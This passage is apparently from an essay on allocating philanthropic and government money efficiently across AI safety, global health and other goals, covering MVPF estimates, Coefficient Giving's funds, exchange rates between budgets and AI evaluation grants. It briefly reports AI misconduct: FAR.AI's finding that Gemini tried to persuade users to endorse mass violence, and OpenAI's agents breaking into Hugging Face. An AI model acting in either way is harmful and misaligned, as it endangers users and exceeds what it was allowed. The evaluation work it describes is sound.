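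A single landowner can act on an efficiency analysis more easily because it doesn't have to persuade thousands of neighbours. Kamehameha Schools, an educational trust and the largest private landowner in Hawaii, compared three plans for a money-losing block of land on O'ahu: sugarcane for fuel, a housing development, and a mix of farming and native forest. All three would have raised income, but only the mix of farming and forest would also have stored more carbon. The trust considered these results along with concerns such as jobs and sacred burial grounds when it chose a plan.

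### Programmes that repay their cost

Some programmes eventually bring the government more money than it spends on them. In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (2020), the economists Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser look for such programmes among past US policies. They use a ratio called the *marginal value of public funds*, or MVPF:

MVPF = what the recipients would pay for the policy ÷ the policy's net cost to the government

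The net cost is the initial spending minus any extra tax revenue and later savings. Suppose a children's health programme costs $100 million and is worth $150 million to the families. If the children grow up healthier, earn more and pay an extra $40 million in tax (at today's value), the net cost is $60 million and the MVPF is 2.5.

If they pay an extra $120 million instead, the net cost is minus $20 million, meaning the government ends up with $20 million more than it started with. The families have gained too, and Hendren and Sprung-Keyser call the MVPF infinite in such cases. If the programme harms nobody and the government uses the surplus to cut everyone's taxes, everyone ends up better off. Most reallocations fail this strict, person-by-person test of improvement. The government could also spend the surplus on AI safety without taking money from health.

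A high but finite MVPF doesn't have this property. Suppose a job-training scheme has an MVPF of 0.8 and a college grant has one of 2. Moving $1 million of net cost from the first to the second takes $800,000 of benefits from the trainees and gives $2 million of benefits to the students. That may be a good decision, but the trainees lose, and the MVPF doesn't determine how much their loss should count.

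Hendren and Sprung-Keyser calculated MVPFs from existing studies of many policy changes over several decades. They found the highest returns in health and education programmes for children from low-income families, and many of these repaid their cost. Spending on adults generally returned less.

The results depend on forecasts of people's earnings over a whole career, because researchers often see only the first few years of adult income. If the children in the example pay an extra $90 million in tax instead of $120 million, the MVPF is 15. The programme would still be an excellent use of money, but the government would no longer get all of it back. The estimates also describe past programmes, and the next expansion may reach children who need it less.

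In this case governments did make some of the improvements, since the study covers policies they had already adopted. The successes include several expansions that brought more children into Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. But the evidence that such a programme repays its cost often arrives decades after the decision to fund it.

### Research budgets and expert judgement

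Public research is the closest of these fields to AI safety, because a funder has to choose projects before anyone knows what they will discover. In *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions* (2017), Laura Díaz Anadón, Erin Baker and Valentina Bosetti discuss ways to do this for energy. The general approach has four steps:

1. Ask experts how likely a technology is to reach various costs under different research budgets.
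2. Put these costs into a model of the energy economy, to see what cheaper solar power or batteries would change.
3. Repeat this many times to get a range of results for each portfolio of research.
4. Look for portfolios that do well on average, or that hold up when the experts disagree.

The best use of research money can depend on which expert the funder trusts. Suppose a funder could spend $100 million on either battery research or nuclear research, and a breakthrough in either would be equally valuable. One expert gives batteries a 30% chance of a breakthrough and another gives them 5%, while both give nuclear 15%. Batteries have the higher average estimate, at 17.5%, but a funder who trusts the second expert should choose nuclear.

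Analysts can instead compare portfolios under each expert's estimates separately. If one portfolio beats another under every expert's estimates, the funder can drop the worse one without deciding which expert to believe. This would be useful in AI safety, where people disagree about facts at least as much as about values.

But energy forecasts are easier to check than forecasts about AI safety. Battery prices eventually show which expert was closer, whereas nobody can measure how much a grant reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe. Experts in both fields may also be too optimistic about the research they do for a living.

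This kind of analysis mostly concerns future spending, so it doesn't produce an estimate of past waste like Tengs and Graham's. It is also hard to know whether it has led any government to improve its energy budget, since budgets can change for many other reasons.

No published efficiency frontier appears to include AI safety. Rethink Priorities' model comes closest, but it produces a single recommended division of money rather than a frontier, and it doesn't measure how far any real funder is from the frontier.

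### Why public money stays where it is

Most of these gains depend on moving money between organizations that report to different people. In the US, an agency needs legal authority to move money from one account to another, and different subcommittees of Congress write the spending bills for different departments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. If $5 million would do more good at the CDC than at the AI center, neither director can move it. Congress can, but the subcommittee that gives up the money gets little credit for what the money achieves elsewhere.

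Money saved on one goal often doesn't reach another. An agency that finds a cheaper way to do its job may keep the savings for its own projects or lose them in next year's budget. Savings from regulation are even harder to redirect, because much of the cost falls on companies. If the EPA had dropped its rule for phosphorus plants, the plants would have kept the $2.8 million a year that the controls cost. Congress would still have had to pass a tax or find money elsewhere to fund sickle cell screening.

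Timing causes a similar problem for programmes that repay their cost. A health agency pays for a child's care now, and the Treasury collects the extra tax when the child is 40. Congress usually looks at a bill's effect on the budget over ten years, which leaves out most of the repayment, so the programme looks like a net expense even if it will eventually leave the government with more money.

People who lose from a more efficient allocation also resist it, and they are easier to identify than those who gain. Patients whom NICE refuses a drug know its name and can campaign for it. If NICE approves the drug, other patients lose care, but they are scattered across the country, and most will never know why they waited longer or saw a nurse less often. A minister who cares only about the next election would approve the drug, even if those patients lose more than twice as many years of healthy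 life as it adds.

Paying people who lose from a policy can help if the gain is large enough. A landowner in Oregon, for example, may accept a good offer for a patch of prairie. But the payment needs an appropriation, and an official who doesn't know the lowest price the owner would accept will either pay too much or fail to buy the land that matters.

Foundations face fewer of these obstacles. Coefficient Giving is more like Kamehameha Schools than Congress, because its leaders can move uncommitted money between AI safety and global health without passing a law. They still have to deal with programme teams that want to protect their budgets, and charities that lose grants will complain just as strongly as patients who lose access to a drug.

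## Checking exchange rates between goals across budgets and years

Since 2016, Coefficient Giving has deliberately funded several causes that it does not rank on one scale. This keeps one cause from taking all the money, but it can also leave a single foundation trading safety for health at two different rates. When that happens, reallocating money can advance both goals.

### Why Open Philanthropy split its money

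*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016), by a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), begins with the case against splitting money between causes. At the time, GiveWell estimated that its top malaria charity could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that cage-free campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns would then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, 100 times as much if it counts for 1% of a person's, and none if it counts for nothing. Very few weights make the two causes about equal, so a funder that followed its best guess would put nearly everything into one of them.

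Karnofsky's first reason for splitting anyway is diminishing returns. He guesses that in fields like farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal shares of money and finds ten worldviews plausible. The first share given to the best worldview does 5 units of good, and the first share given to any other does 1. Putting all ten shares behind the best worldview yields 10 units, while giving one share to each yields 14. But if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, concentrating the money does better. So the argument can't settle a dispute in which one worldview may be 10,000 times as good as another, and Karnofsky accepts that it works only when the worldviews have fairly similar expected value.

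In his ethical argument, Karnofsky imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that the rich one should support everyone's main causes, up to the point where returns fall steeply. The rich person would lose at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others would gain far more. Karnofsky also expects practical benefits, such as having trained staff in a field that the foundation may later favour. He doesn't recommend the policy to someone who gives $100,000 a year.

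A 2018 update from Open Philanthropy points out that the choice of unit can change which cause looks better. Suppose a funder thinks a chicken's life is equally likely to be worth 1% of a human life or nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical and helping the people is better. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations, so Open Philanthropy doubted that any exchange rate between the two causes would be neutral.

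### From buckets to funds

The 2018 update therefore proposed dividing the foundation's capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. Buckets for the long-term future, including AI safety, would probably get at least half of the capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Staff would compare each grant only with the last dollar spent from the same bucket.

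In November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and organised its work into funds for areas such as global health, AI safety and animal welfare. Outside donors can now join the fund they prefer. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports that other donors have given more than $300 million for health and wellbeing in the last few years.

Most of the money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. The 2018 update left the final division between buckets to them, and they presumably still decide it. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, global health has received the largest share of the more than $4 billion they have donated. AI may be catching up. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient, projects about $1 billion of AI grants from their foundation in 2026.

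Coefficient's move to funds makes some swaps harder. If an outside donor gives money for malaria, Coefficient can't lend it to the AI fund, so only the couple's own money can move between causes.

### Reading the rate from a foundation's grants

A foundation that refuses to state an exchange rate still reveals one through its decisions. Sempere gets his range of 0.2 to 0.6 reds per green from two comparisons between grants of equal cost:

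- The foundation funded a grant worth 10 greens and refused one worth 2 reds. If it chose well by its own standards, a green is worth at least 2/10, or 0.2 reds.
- It funded a grant worth 3 reds and refused one worth 5 greens. A green is therefore worth at most 3/5, or 0.6 reds.

Now suppose that grant opportunities are poor for green and good for red one year, and the budgets stay the same. The foundation funds a grant worth 4 greens and refuses one worth 4 reds. This implies that a green is worth at least 1 red, which is inconsistent with a value of at most 0.6.

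The grants themselves show what the foundation missed. If each costs $1 million, it could have replaced the 3 reds with 5 greens in the first year and the 4 greens with 4 reds in the second. It would have ended up with one more green and one more red for the same money. (This assumes that it refused the grants because of what they would achieve, and not because of a legal problem, for example.)

### A million dollars there and back

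The test is simpler when the foundation knows what its last $1 million buys in each year:

| What the last $1 million buys | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G | 10 units | 5 units |
| Goal R | 4 units | 6 units |

The foundation gives up 0.4 units of R for each unit of G it gains in year one, and 1.2 in year two. If it moves $1 million from R to G in year one, it gains 10 units of G and loses 4 of R. If it then moves $1 million from G to R in year two, it loses 5 units of G and gains 6 of R. Over the two years, it gains 5 units of G and 2 of R without changing its total spending in either year.

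The gain shrinks as more money moves. Suppose each million added to a goal in a given year lowers the return on its next million that year by 1 unit for G or 0.5 for R, and each million taken away raises it by the same amount. The second million moved then adds 3 G and 1 R, the third adds 1 G and no R, and a fourth would reduce both goals. The foundation should therefore move $3 million in each direction.

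Nobody has to decide what a unit of G is worth in units of R. The managers of the G budget only have to see that their money buys more this year, and the managers of the R budget that theirs will buy more next year. One critic of Sempere pointed out that a funder with a single worldview has the same problem if it spends a fixed amount every year, so the problem isn't really about worldviews. The solution is to let each budget move its own money between years. In the example, G would gain 5 units by spending $1 million early, and R would gain 2 by saving $1 million, which are the same gains as from the swap.

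A budget's spending is well timed when its last dollar this year buys as much as that dollar plus interest would buy next year. If two budgets meet this condition at the same interest rate, their returns change by the same factor from one year to the next, so the exchange rate between them stays constant.

That weakens one of Sempere's criticisms of Open Philanthropy. He quotes its plan to give every bucket its own benchmark as evidence of inconsistent values. But the same plan allowed each bucket's money to be saved instead of granted, and choosing well between the two would keep the exchange rates consistent. Part of the money for GiveWell's charities worked this way. Open Philanthropy set aside 5% of its capital for them, to be spent whenever it would do the most good, and offered GiveWell schedules ranging from under five years to more than 50. GiveWell chose a pace near the fast end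 but kept some money back in case better opportunities appeared.

His argument applies better to another part of the update, which favours stable yearly budgets for each cause. Open Philanthropy wanted these so that specialist staff could plan ahead and nobody would have to compare every malaria grant with every AI grant, which is difficult when different people know about each. It also preferred gradual cuts, and sudden ones can do damage. If losing $1 million in year one forces a charity to lay off staff and loses R an extra 2 units, R gains nothing from the swap.

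### Objections to lending between budgets

Another critic replied that separate budgets are like several people with different preferences, and a group of people doesn't have to maximise a single function. That seems right, but the people in the example would still want to trade, because each would get more of what they care about. Sempere goes further and wants the funder to estimate how much it values each cause, rather than negotiate rates that may depend on who is more stubborn. His example shows that the rate should be the same in both years but not what it should be, so it doesn't support this extra step.

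Sempere also gives a deliberately absurd example in which one koala is the last animal on earth. A fixed budget for animals would all be spent on the koala, even if the money could help many people instead. A critic answered that a budget should follow a moral outlook rather than a cause. A funder whose outlook counts both animals and people would then help the people instead of the koala. Coefficient's funds are now named after causes, so this answer works only if somebody above the funds moves money between them when opportunities change.

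The most serious objection is that the borrower may never repay. Suppose the staff of an AI safety budget grow more alarmed every year. They borrow $10 million a year from the animal welfare budget and promise to repay it when they become less worried. After five years they owe $50 million and are more worried than ever. Separate budgets were meant to protect animal welfare in case the AI staff are completely wrong, and the loans have removed that protection.

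A fixed repayment date solves much of this. In the two-year example, G would repay its $1 million in year two whatever its managers then believed. If G's opportunities had improved to 12 units per million, R would still gain its 2 units over the two years, and G, the borrower, would lose 2 because of its own bad forecast. A limit on total debt would help too. The critic suggested that the AI staff predict in advance what would make them more or less alarmed, though he thought working out those predictions would take a lot of new thinking.

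The result for R still depends on a forecast of R's returns, because nobody knows in year one what money will buy in year two. Suppose the last million in year two could turn out to buy 12 G or 3 R, instead of the forecast 5 G or 6 R. The full swap would then leave the foundation with 2 G and 1 R less than if it hadn't swapped. If these are the only two possibilities, both goals gain on average only if the original forecast has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

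A funder can decide when to spend without detailed forecasts by comparing this year's last grant with what the last grant usually achieves. If the grant is unusually weak, the funder saves the money, and if good grants are going unfunded, it spends some of its future budget now. This works when next year is likely to be fairly ordinary, so it suits global health better than AI safety, where a new type of model can change what researchers need within months.

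Exceptional opportunities are easier to recognise. Open Philanthropy imagines one that improves 2 million years of human life for $1 million, when top charities normally improve one year of human life for $500 and campaigns for chickens improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar. It suggests that the funder should take the opportunity even if chickens lose out, but both groups can gain. If the funder borrows the $1 million from the animal budget and repays $1.1 million from the human budget in an ordinary year, people are still almost 2 million life-years ahead, and chickens gain 100 million chicken-years.

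### Giving before the AI money arrives

The expected wave of donations from AI fortunes could change exchange rates more than an ordinary good or bad year does. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued that if a lot of money will reach your favourite charities next year, a dollar you give now is worth more than one you give then. Transformer reports that he expected to donate on that basis himself.

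The size of the effect depends on how quickly returns fall. Suppose AI fortunes add $2 billion a year to the $1.85 billion planned for AI safety in 2026. An extra dollar would then buy 48% of what it bought before if benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, or 69% if they grow with the square root. A year's interest at 5% would raise these figures only to 50% and 73%.

Other things can favour waiting. A donor who cares only about the good done should wait a year if

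(1 + *i*)(1 − *p*)*m* > 1

where *i* is the interest rate, *p* is the chance that the money will come too late to affect the danger, and *m* is what a dollar buys next year compared with this year. With interest of 5% and a 3% chance of being too late, waiting pays if *m* is above about 0.98. A large inflow lowers *m*. Better knowledge of which AI systems are dangerous could raise it, and so could having more people to find good grants.

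Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. If they distributed $1.85 billion a year, each would be responsible for an average of $31–62 million. According to Coefficient's recruiting post, many critical gaps have attracted no good applications. Staff then have to work out what is missing and recruit people to do it, which takes more time per dollar than judging proposals. Coefficient closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this work.

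Kaufman's advice may therefore be right for a donor who already knows a good charity that needs money, but wrong for one who would have to rush. A foundation could also hire grantmakers this year and keep part of its grant money until they have found projects.

A funder with two goals also has to compare how fast the returns to each one fall. In health, too, the cheapest opportunities get funded first. Astral Codex Ten's *The One Comment All The Real Effective Altruists Had About “The Altruists”* makes this point about a television character who claims that a dollar can save a life. Donors would have used up such bargains long ago, and GiveWell's estimate is about $5,000 per life saved. New AI money could raise that cost, because many of the likely donors also care about global health. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, in Spear's, reports that more than 60 current and former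 Anthropic employees have signed a Giving What We Can pledge to give away at least 10% of their income. Giving What We Can supports health, animal welfare and work on risks to humanity.

Suppose the cost of saving a life rises from $5,000 to $15,000 over ten years, so that $1 million saves 67 people instead of 200. Money set aside for later would have to earn 11.6% a year to save as many people as it would now. Suppose also that the safety return halves over the same period, from 10 units per $1 million to 5.

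Early spending is now better for both goals, but the foundation's early budget is limited. Waiting cuts the return on health spending by two-thirds and the return on safety spending by half, so health should have priority for the early money. Moving $1 million from safety to health early saves 200 more lives but loses 10 units of safety. Moving $2.5 million from health to safety later adds 12.5 units of safety but saves 167 fewer lives. Together, the two moves add 2.5 units of safety and save 33 more lives.

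If the cost of saving a life stays at $5,000, the foundation gains from the opposite order. Moving $1 million from health to safety now and $1.5 million from safety to health later would gain 2.5 units of safety and save 100 more lives. Kaufman's argument compares a dollar this year with a dollar next year for a single cause, so it doesn't show which cause a foundation should fund first. A funder that expects the new donors to favour AI safety could reach the opposite answer from one that expects them to favour malaria nets.

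### When AI share prices fall

Donors can't count on the new money. Ben Morton Wright, a philanthropy consultant quoted by Spear's, praised the pledge by Anthropic's founders but saw no hard evidence yet of billions going to big problems. Much of the money also depends on the share prices of the companies whose products safety groups study. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. She cites Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

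This seems overstated for now. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, accounts for about 14% of the philanthropic money expected for AI safety in 2026. Coefficient depends mainly on Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune, which came from Facebook. In November 2025, Forbes India put their Anthropic stake at about $500 million, compared with roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and their foundation. They had already moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. If the vehicle has kept it, the stake is probably worth several times as much now, but it would still be a minor part of their wealth. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, is a large AI developer, so a crash in AI shares could hurt their Facebook fortune too.

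The exposure would grow if AI fortunes became a main source of funding. Suppose they provide $2 billion a year for safety and other donors provide $1.6 billion. If AI shares fall by 70% and donations from those fortunes fall in proportion, total funding drops by 39%, from $3.6 billion to $2.2 billion. Charities would keep what they had already received. Kaufman told Transformer that an industry collapse would not lead to clawbacks like those after FTX, because Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately.

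How much harm this does depends on why the shares fall. If AI stops improving, the danger may recede, and safety groups could manage with less. If investors lose patience while powerful models remain in use, companies may cut their own safety teams just as outside groups lose their donors. Tying safety funding to AI shares can also help, because rapid progress would probably raise both the danger and the money available to reduce it, though this is less useful if the progress happens while the donors' shares are still locked up.

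Borrowing against the expected gifts would be especially risky. A foundation could move $50 million from its health budget to its safety budget this year and plan to repay it from AI donations in 2027. If the shares crashed first, the safety budget would have too little to repay the loan, and the health budget would lose the money. A foundation that allows such a loan should make sure the safety budget could repay it from other sources.

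Exchange rates can also differ between a boom and a crash, which makes a kind of insurance possible. Suppose an extra $1 million buys 2 units of safety in a boom, when the field has plenty of money, and 6 in a crash. For health, it buys 3 units in both cases. Funders could agree to move $1.5 million from safety to health in a boom and $1 million from health to safety in a crash. If the two are equally likely, safety gains 1.5 units on average and health gains 0.75, though health would still lose 3 units in a crash.

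Donors can get much of the same protection by selling some AI shares and buying other investments. Anthropic's employees may be reluctant to do so. When the company let them sell shares in early 2026, buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers because many employees thought the shares were still too cheap.

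## Projects that affect more than one goal

A foundation can gain by moving money between budgets and years even if every project serves only one goal. But some projects have *joint effects*, meaning they serve several goals or advance one while setting another back.

### Scoring a project on every goal

To find joint effects, an analyst can make a table with a row for each project and a column for each goal. Each cell records the project's effect on that goal compared with not funding it, with a minus sign for harms. If nobody has looked for an effect, the analyst should mark the cell "unknown" rather than zero.

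Suppose $1 million buys 10 units of safety from the best safety programme, or 10 units of health from the best health programme. Four other projects cost $1 million each. The last column shows what each project's safety and health results would cost if the funder bought them separately from those two programmes.

| Project | Safety | Health | Cost of the same results from the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
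| K | 6 | 6 | $1.2m |
| L | 4 | 4 | $0.8m |
| M | 9 | 0.5 | $0.95m |
| N | 11 | −2 | $0.9m |

Only K is worth its price. It is well behind the specialist on each goal, but a funder that now spends $600,000 on each specialist could switch to K, get the same results and have $200,000 left over. (Programme C was in every efficient set in the five-programme example for the same reason.)

Project N produces more safety than the specialist, but it is less efficient once its harm to health is counted. Repairing that harm would cost $200,000, bringing the total cost of N's 11 units of safety to $1.2 million. The specialist could produce the same 11 units for $1.1 million.

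In general, suppose a dollar buys *a* units of safety from one specialist or *b* units of health from the other. A project that costs *c* and yields *s* units of safety and *h* of health belongs in some efficient allocation if

*s*/*a* + *h*/*b* > *c*

Each additional goal adds a term to the test, so a project with modest benefits for four goals can pass even if it is far from the best option for any of them. The test assumes that programmes that specialise in a single goal can grow or shrink at constant returns. If programmes must be funded in full or not at all, the analyst has to compare whole sets of programmes.

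K doesn't belong in every efficient allocation. It gives the best value only when a unit of safety is worth between two-thirds and one and a half units of health. A funder that cares only about safety should fund the safety specialist instead.

Neither of the foundation's managers would fund K alone, because it produces only 6 units toward each manager's goal, while a specialist project produces 10 for the same $1 million. But if they split the cost of K, each gets 6 units for $500,000, instead of the 5 that a specialist project would produce for that amount.

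The same arithmetic helps when one of the benefits is uncertain. If K's safety benefit is well established but its health benefit is not, K breaks even if 4 of the 6 claimed units of health are real. The funder can then judge whether at least two-thirds of the claimed health benefit is real, which is easier than estimating the exact amount.

### Pandemic and cyber defences

Better masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection of new pathogens could limit an outbreak whether it began in nature or with someone using AI to design a virus. Coefficient Giving expected to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in the year it issued an open call for proposals. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes both biological and cyber defence, so two funders could back the same project, with one recording it as biosecurity and the other as AI safety.

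The benefit against natural disease is easier to measure, because researchers can install air filters in some care homes and not others, and count infections. They can't run that test for an AI-assisted outbreak, and an attacker might design a pathogen to get around the defences. A vaccine against one strain of flu would probably help only against natural disease.

Suppose defences costing $100 million a year would cut deaths in any pandemic by 1%, and there is a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic that kills 20 million people. The defences would save an average of 4,000 lives a year from natural pandemics. At GiveWell's estimate of about $5,000 per life, health charities could save as many for $20 million, so the defences would be a poor purchase for natural pandemics alone. But the health benefit covers a fifth of the cost, so protection against AI-assisted pandemics would in effect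 cost a safety budget only $80 million.

The case for cyber defence is similar but has less evidence behind it. A hospital that fixes its software protects patients from ordinary criminals as well as from AI systems that break into networks. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find and exploit security flaws faster and more reliably than most human specialists. That is a reason to expect more attacks, but it doesn't show that a particular defensive grant prevents any.

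The attacks a project prevents are much harder to count than the flaws it fixes, because an attacker who can't get into one hospital may try the next one. Fixing software that thousands of hospitals share should do more good than protecting a single hospital, since it leaves attackers with fewer other targets. A tool that finds flaws can also help attackers, and an analyst should include that harm in the table.

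### Public capacity to evaluate AI models

Governments increasingly want to test powerful AI models before or soon after release. The EU AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. In June, a US executive order directed the government to evaluate models' cyber capabilities, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that the small government teams that do this testing need outside expertise even for basic work. It made five grants, worth about $1.16 million in total.

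| Recipient | Grant | Result so far | Hoped-for benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Google changed Gemini after an earlier FAR.AI test | EU standards on manipulation that regulators can enforce |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Took over two international coordination groups | A joint response when a major model comes out |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | None reported | Measurements for the EU AI Office |
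| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Coverage in national newspapers and on BBC radio | Continued political support for Britain's AI Security Institute |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | The US evaluation centre, CAISI, adopted its data format | Test results that people can compare |

The FAR.AI result is the strongest. FAR.AI found that Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is a large measured change in the model's behaviour, though not in violence itself. It also came before the grant, so Founders Pledge is betting that FAR.AI can achieve a similar result again.

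The other results are outputs. CAISI adopted a data format, which shows that somebody found it useful, but the benefit depends on whether an official uses the data to catch a problem and a company then fixes it.

Evaluation serves a second goal only if the test concerns that goal. Testing whether a model helps people make pathogens serves biosecurity as well as AI safety, while testing whether it hides its intentions from its developers mostly serves AI safety. Founders Pledge reports no effects on health or pandemic risk from its five grants, so crediting all evaluation work with improving biosecurity would count a benefit that nobody has shown.

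### AI company shares for malaria nets

Coefficient Giving donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets, so its investments in AI safety and biosecurity also fund global health. According to the October 2026 announcement, Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient invests in companies because some important safety work happens there and the investments can return some of the value to philanthropy, and it gives the shares away immediately to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent".

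The arrangement therefore serves AI safety, biosecurity and health, and protects Coefficient's credibility on policy. Whether it is an improvement without loss depends on what Coefficient would otherwise have done with the money.

Suppose a company would use $10 million to build a security tool worth 20 units of safety, whether the money came as a grant or as an investment. An investment has a 30% chance of producing shares worth $20 million and otherwise returns nothing. If the funder donates any proceeds to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), AMF receives $6 million on average, enough to save about 1,200 lives at $5,000 each. A grant to the same company would provide the same safety benefit but no money for AMF.

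But Coefficient could instead have kept the shares and spent the $6 million in proceeds on safety. Compared with that option, the arrangement is a tradeoff. And if a nonprofit could have produced 22 units of safety with the original $10 million, choosing the company means 2 fewer units of safety. This could happen if staff start to favour companies whose shares look likely to rise, even when other organisations would do more for safety.

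The main risk for health is that people treat the gift of shares in AI companies as cash. Donors who hear that a charity will receive these shares may give to a different charity, and the shares could become worthless. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) says the gift won't produce cash for some time and that donations remain as vital as ever. AMF also says it could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years, so it is unlikely to run out of uses for the money.

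For now, Coefficient's money matters far more to AMF. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with $212 million from Coefficient and the rest from GiveWell. In November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $2 billion for GiveWell's expanded malaria work over the next two years.

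These large grants also slightly weaken the claim to independence. If AI shares made AMF rich, Coefficient could spend less of its own money on nets, so it would still benefit when the companies did well. That interest is much more remote than owning the shares. Future donors may be a bigger concern. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and likely to be one of the two main vehicles for the new AI philanthropy. Coefficient would still have a reason to keep those donors happy even if it gave away its own shares.

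Tuna and Moskovitz dealt with their Anthropic stake differently. Tuna told Forbes India that they moved it into a nonprofit vehicle to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest and to put any large return back into philanthropy. That left them free to choose the cause later, whereas the new arrangement commits the money to malaria in advance. This is less flexible, but it makes it harder for critics to claim that Coefficient's policy work will enlarge its own budget.

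### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

A project can also affect more than one goal through public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used survey experiments to test the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and job losses. Participants read news headlines about AI that stressed catastrophic risk, present harms or benefits, and then reported their concerns.

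In online experiments, warnings of AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. They worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, says there were three experiments, with participants from the US and the UK. Hoes puts the total sample at 10,800 in a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

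Failing to find an effect is informative only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. If each experiment had 3,600 people in four equal groups, it would usually detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between two groups, enough to move a person with a median level of worry to about the 45th or 55th percentile. The experiments therefore seem large enough to rule out a big distraction from reading a few headlines, but they could easily have missed an effect half that size. They also can't show the effect of reading such headlines for years.

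The result doesn't settle whether AI safety takes money from other goals. People can become more worried about two problems at once, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to cut spending on one to spend more on the other. A warning might convince its board to move $10 million from work on biased algorithms to work on extinction risk, even if the board is just as worried about bias as before. Alarm about AI could also persuade a legislature to increase spending on every kind of AI risk. Hoes kept the claim suitably narrow, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

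### Political spending that provokes opposition

Political spending on AI safety could reduce safety if it provokes enough opposition. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that employees of AI companies will soon have a lot of money for politics but few organisations to give it to. If most of it goes to a few groups with similar tactics, he expects it to energise opponents, raise suspicion and discourage politicians from discussing AI at all. He says high-profile spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject.

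Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would create federal rules modelled on the most ambitious state laws and give CAISI more money and authority. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the Public First political network, ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on the override and, according to Leicht, did not mention the bill's safety provisions.

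One donor could fund outside help for CAISI while another funds a campaign against a bill that would strengthen the agency, and both could reasonably call their spending AI safety.

Leicht recognises the reasons for the campaign. Its supporters think public concern is growing, so a later deal will be better. They also work with labour unions, child safety groups and populists, most of whom would not give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety. That alliance helped the supporters fight an earlier attempt to block state AI laws, but it limits the deals they can now accept.

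Suppose one donor gives $10 million to the main advocacy group, which increases safety by 5 units. A second donor gives the same group another $10 million, which adds 2 units but provokes opposition that removes 4. The group can truthfully report 7 units of improvement, but the net gain is 3, less than the first donation achieved alone. The second donor would have done better to keep the money or find a group that could reach different politicians.

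Leicht's evidence comes mostly from one bill that he liked, and he concedes that it probably would not have passed anyway. He also does not know how many supporters the advertisements scared away. Still, opponents have used the concentration of safety funding as an argument before. David Sacks, for example, cited the billion-dollar total as evidence of a manufactured campaign. Supporting a wider range of groups would probably help, unless opponents discover that the same few donors fund them all.

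### Safety research that advances capabilities

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. This overlap makes progress on safety harder to measure. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that language models' scores on many safety tests rose with their general capabilities. A company could therefore train a larger model and report progress on safety without doing any safety research.

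The correlation mainly shows that some tests are poor proxies for safety. It doesn't show that safety research advances capabilities, because scale could raise both scores. The change Google made after FAR.AI's test is more useful evidence, since getting a model to refuse a harmful request probably doesn't make it much better at science or programming.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2026 warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities. Gan adds that regulators can measure how much computing power a company uses more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. A rule that reserves computing power for safety could therefore support some of the capability progress it was meant to offset.

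### Who should give up computing power for safety

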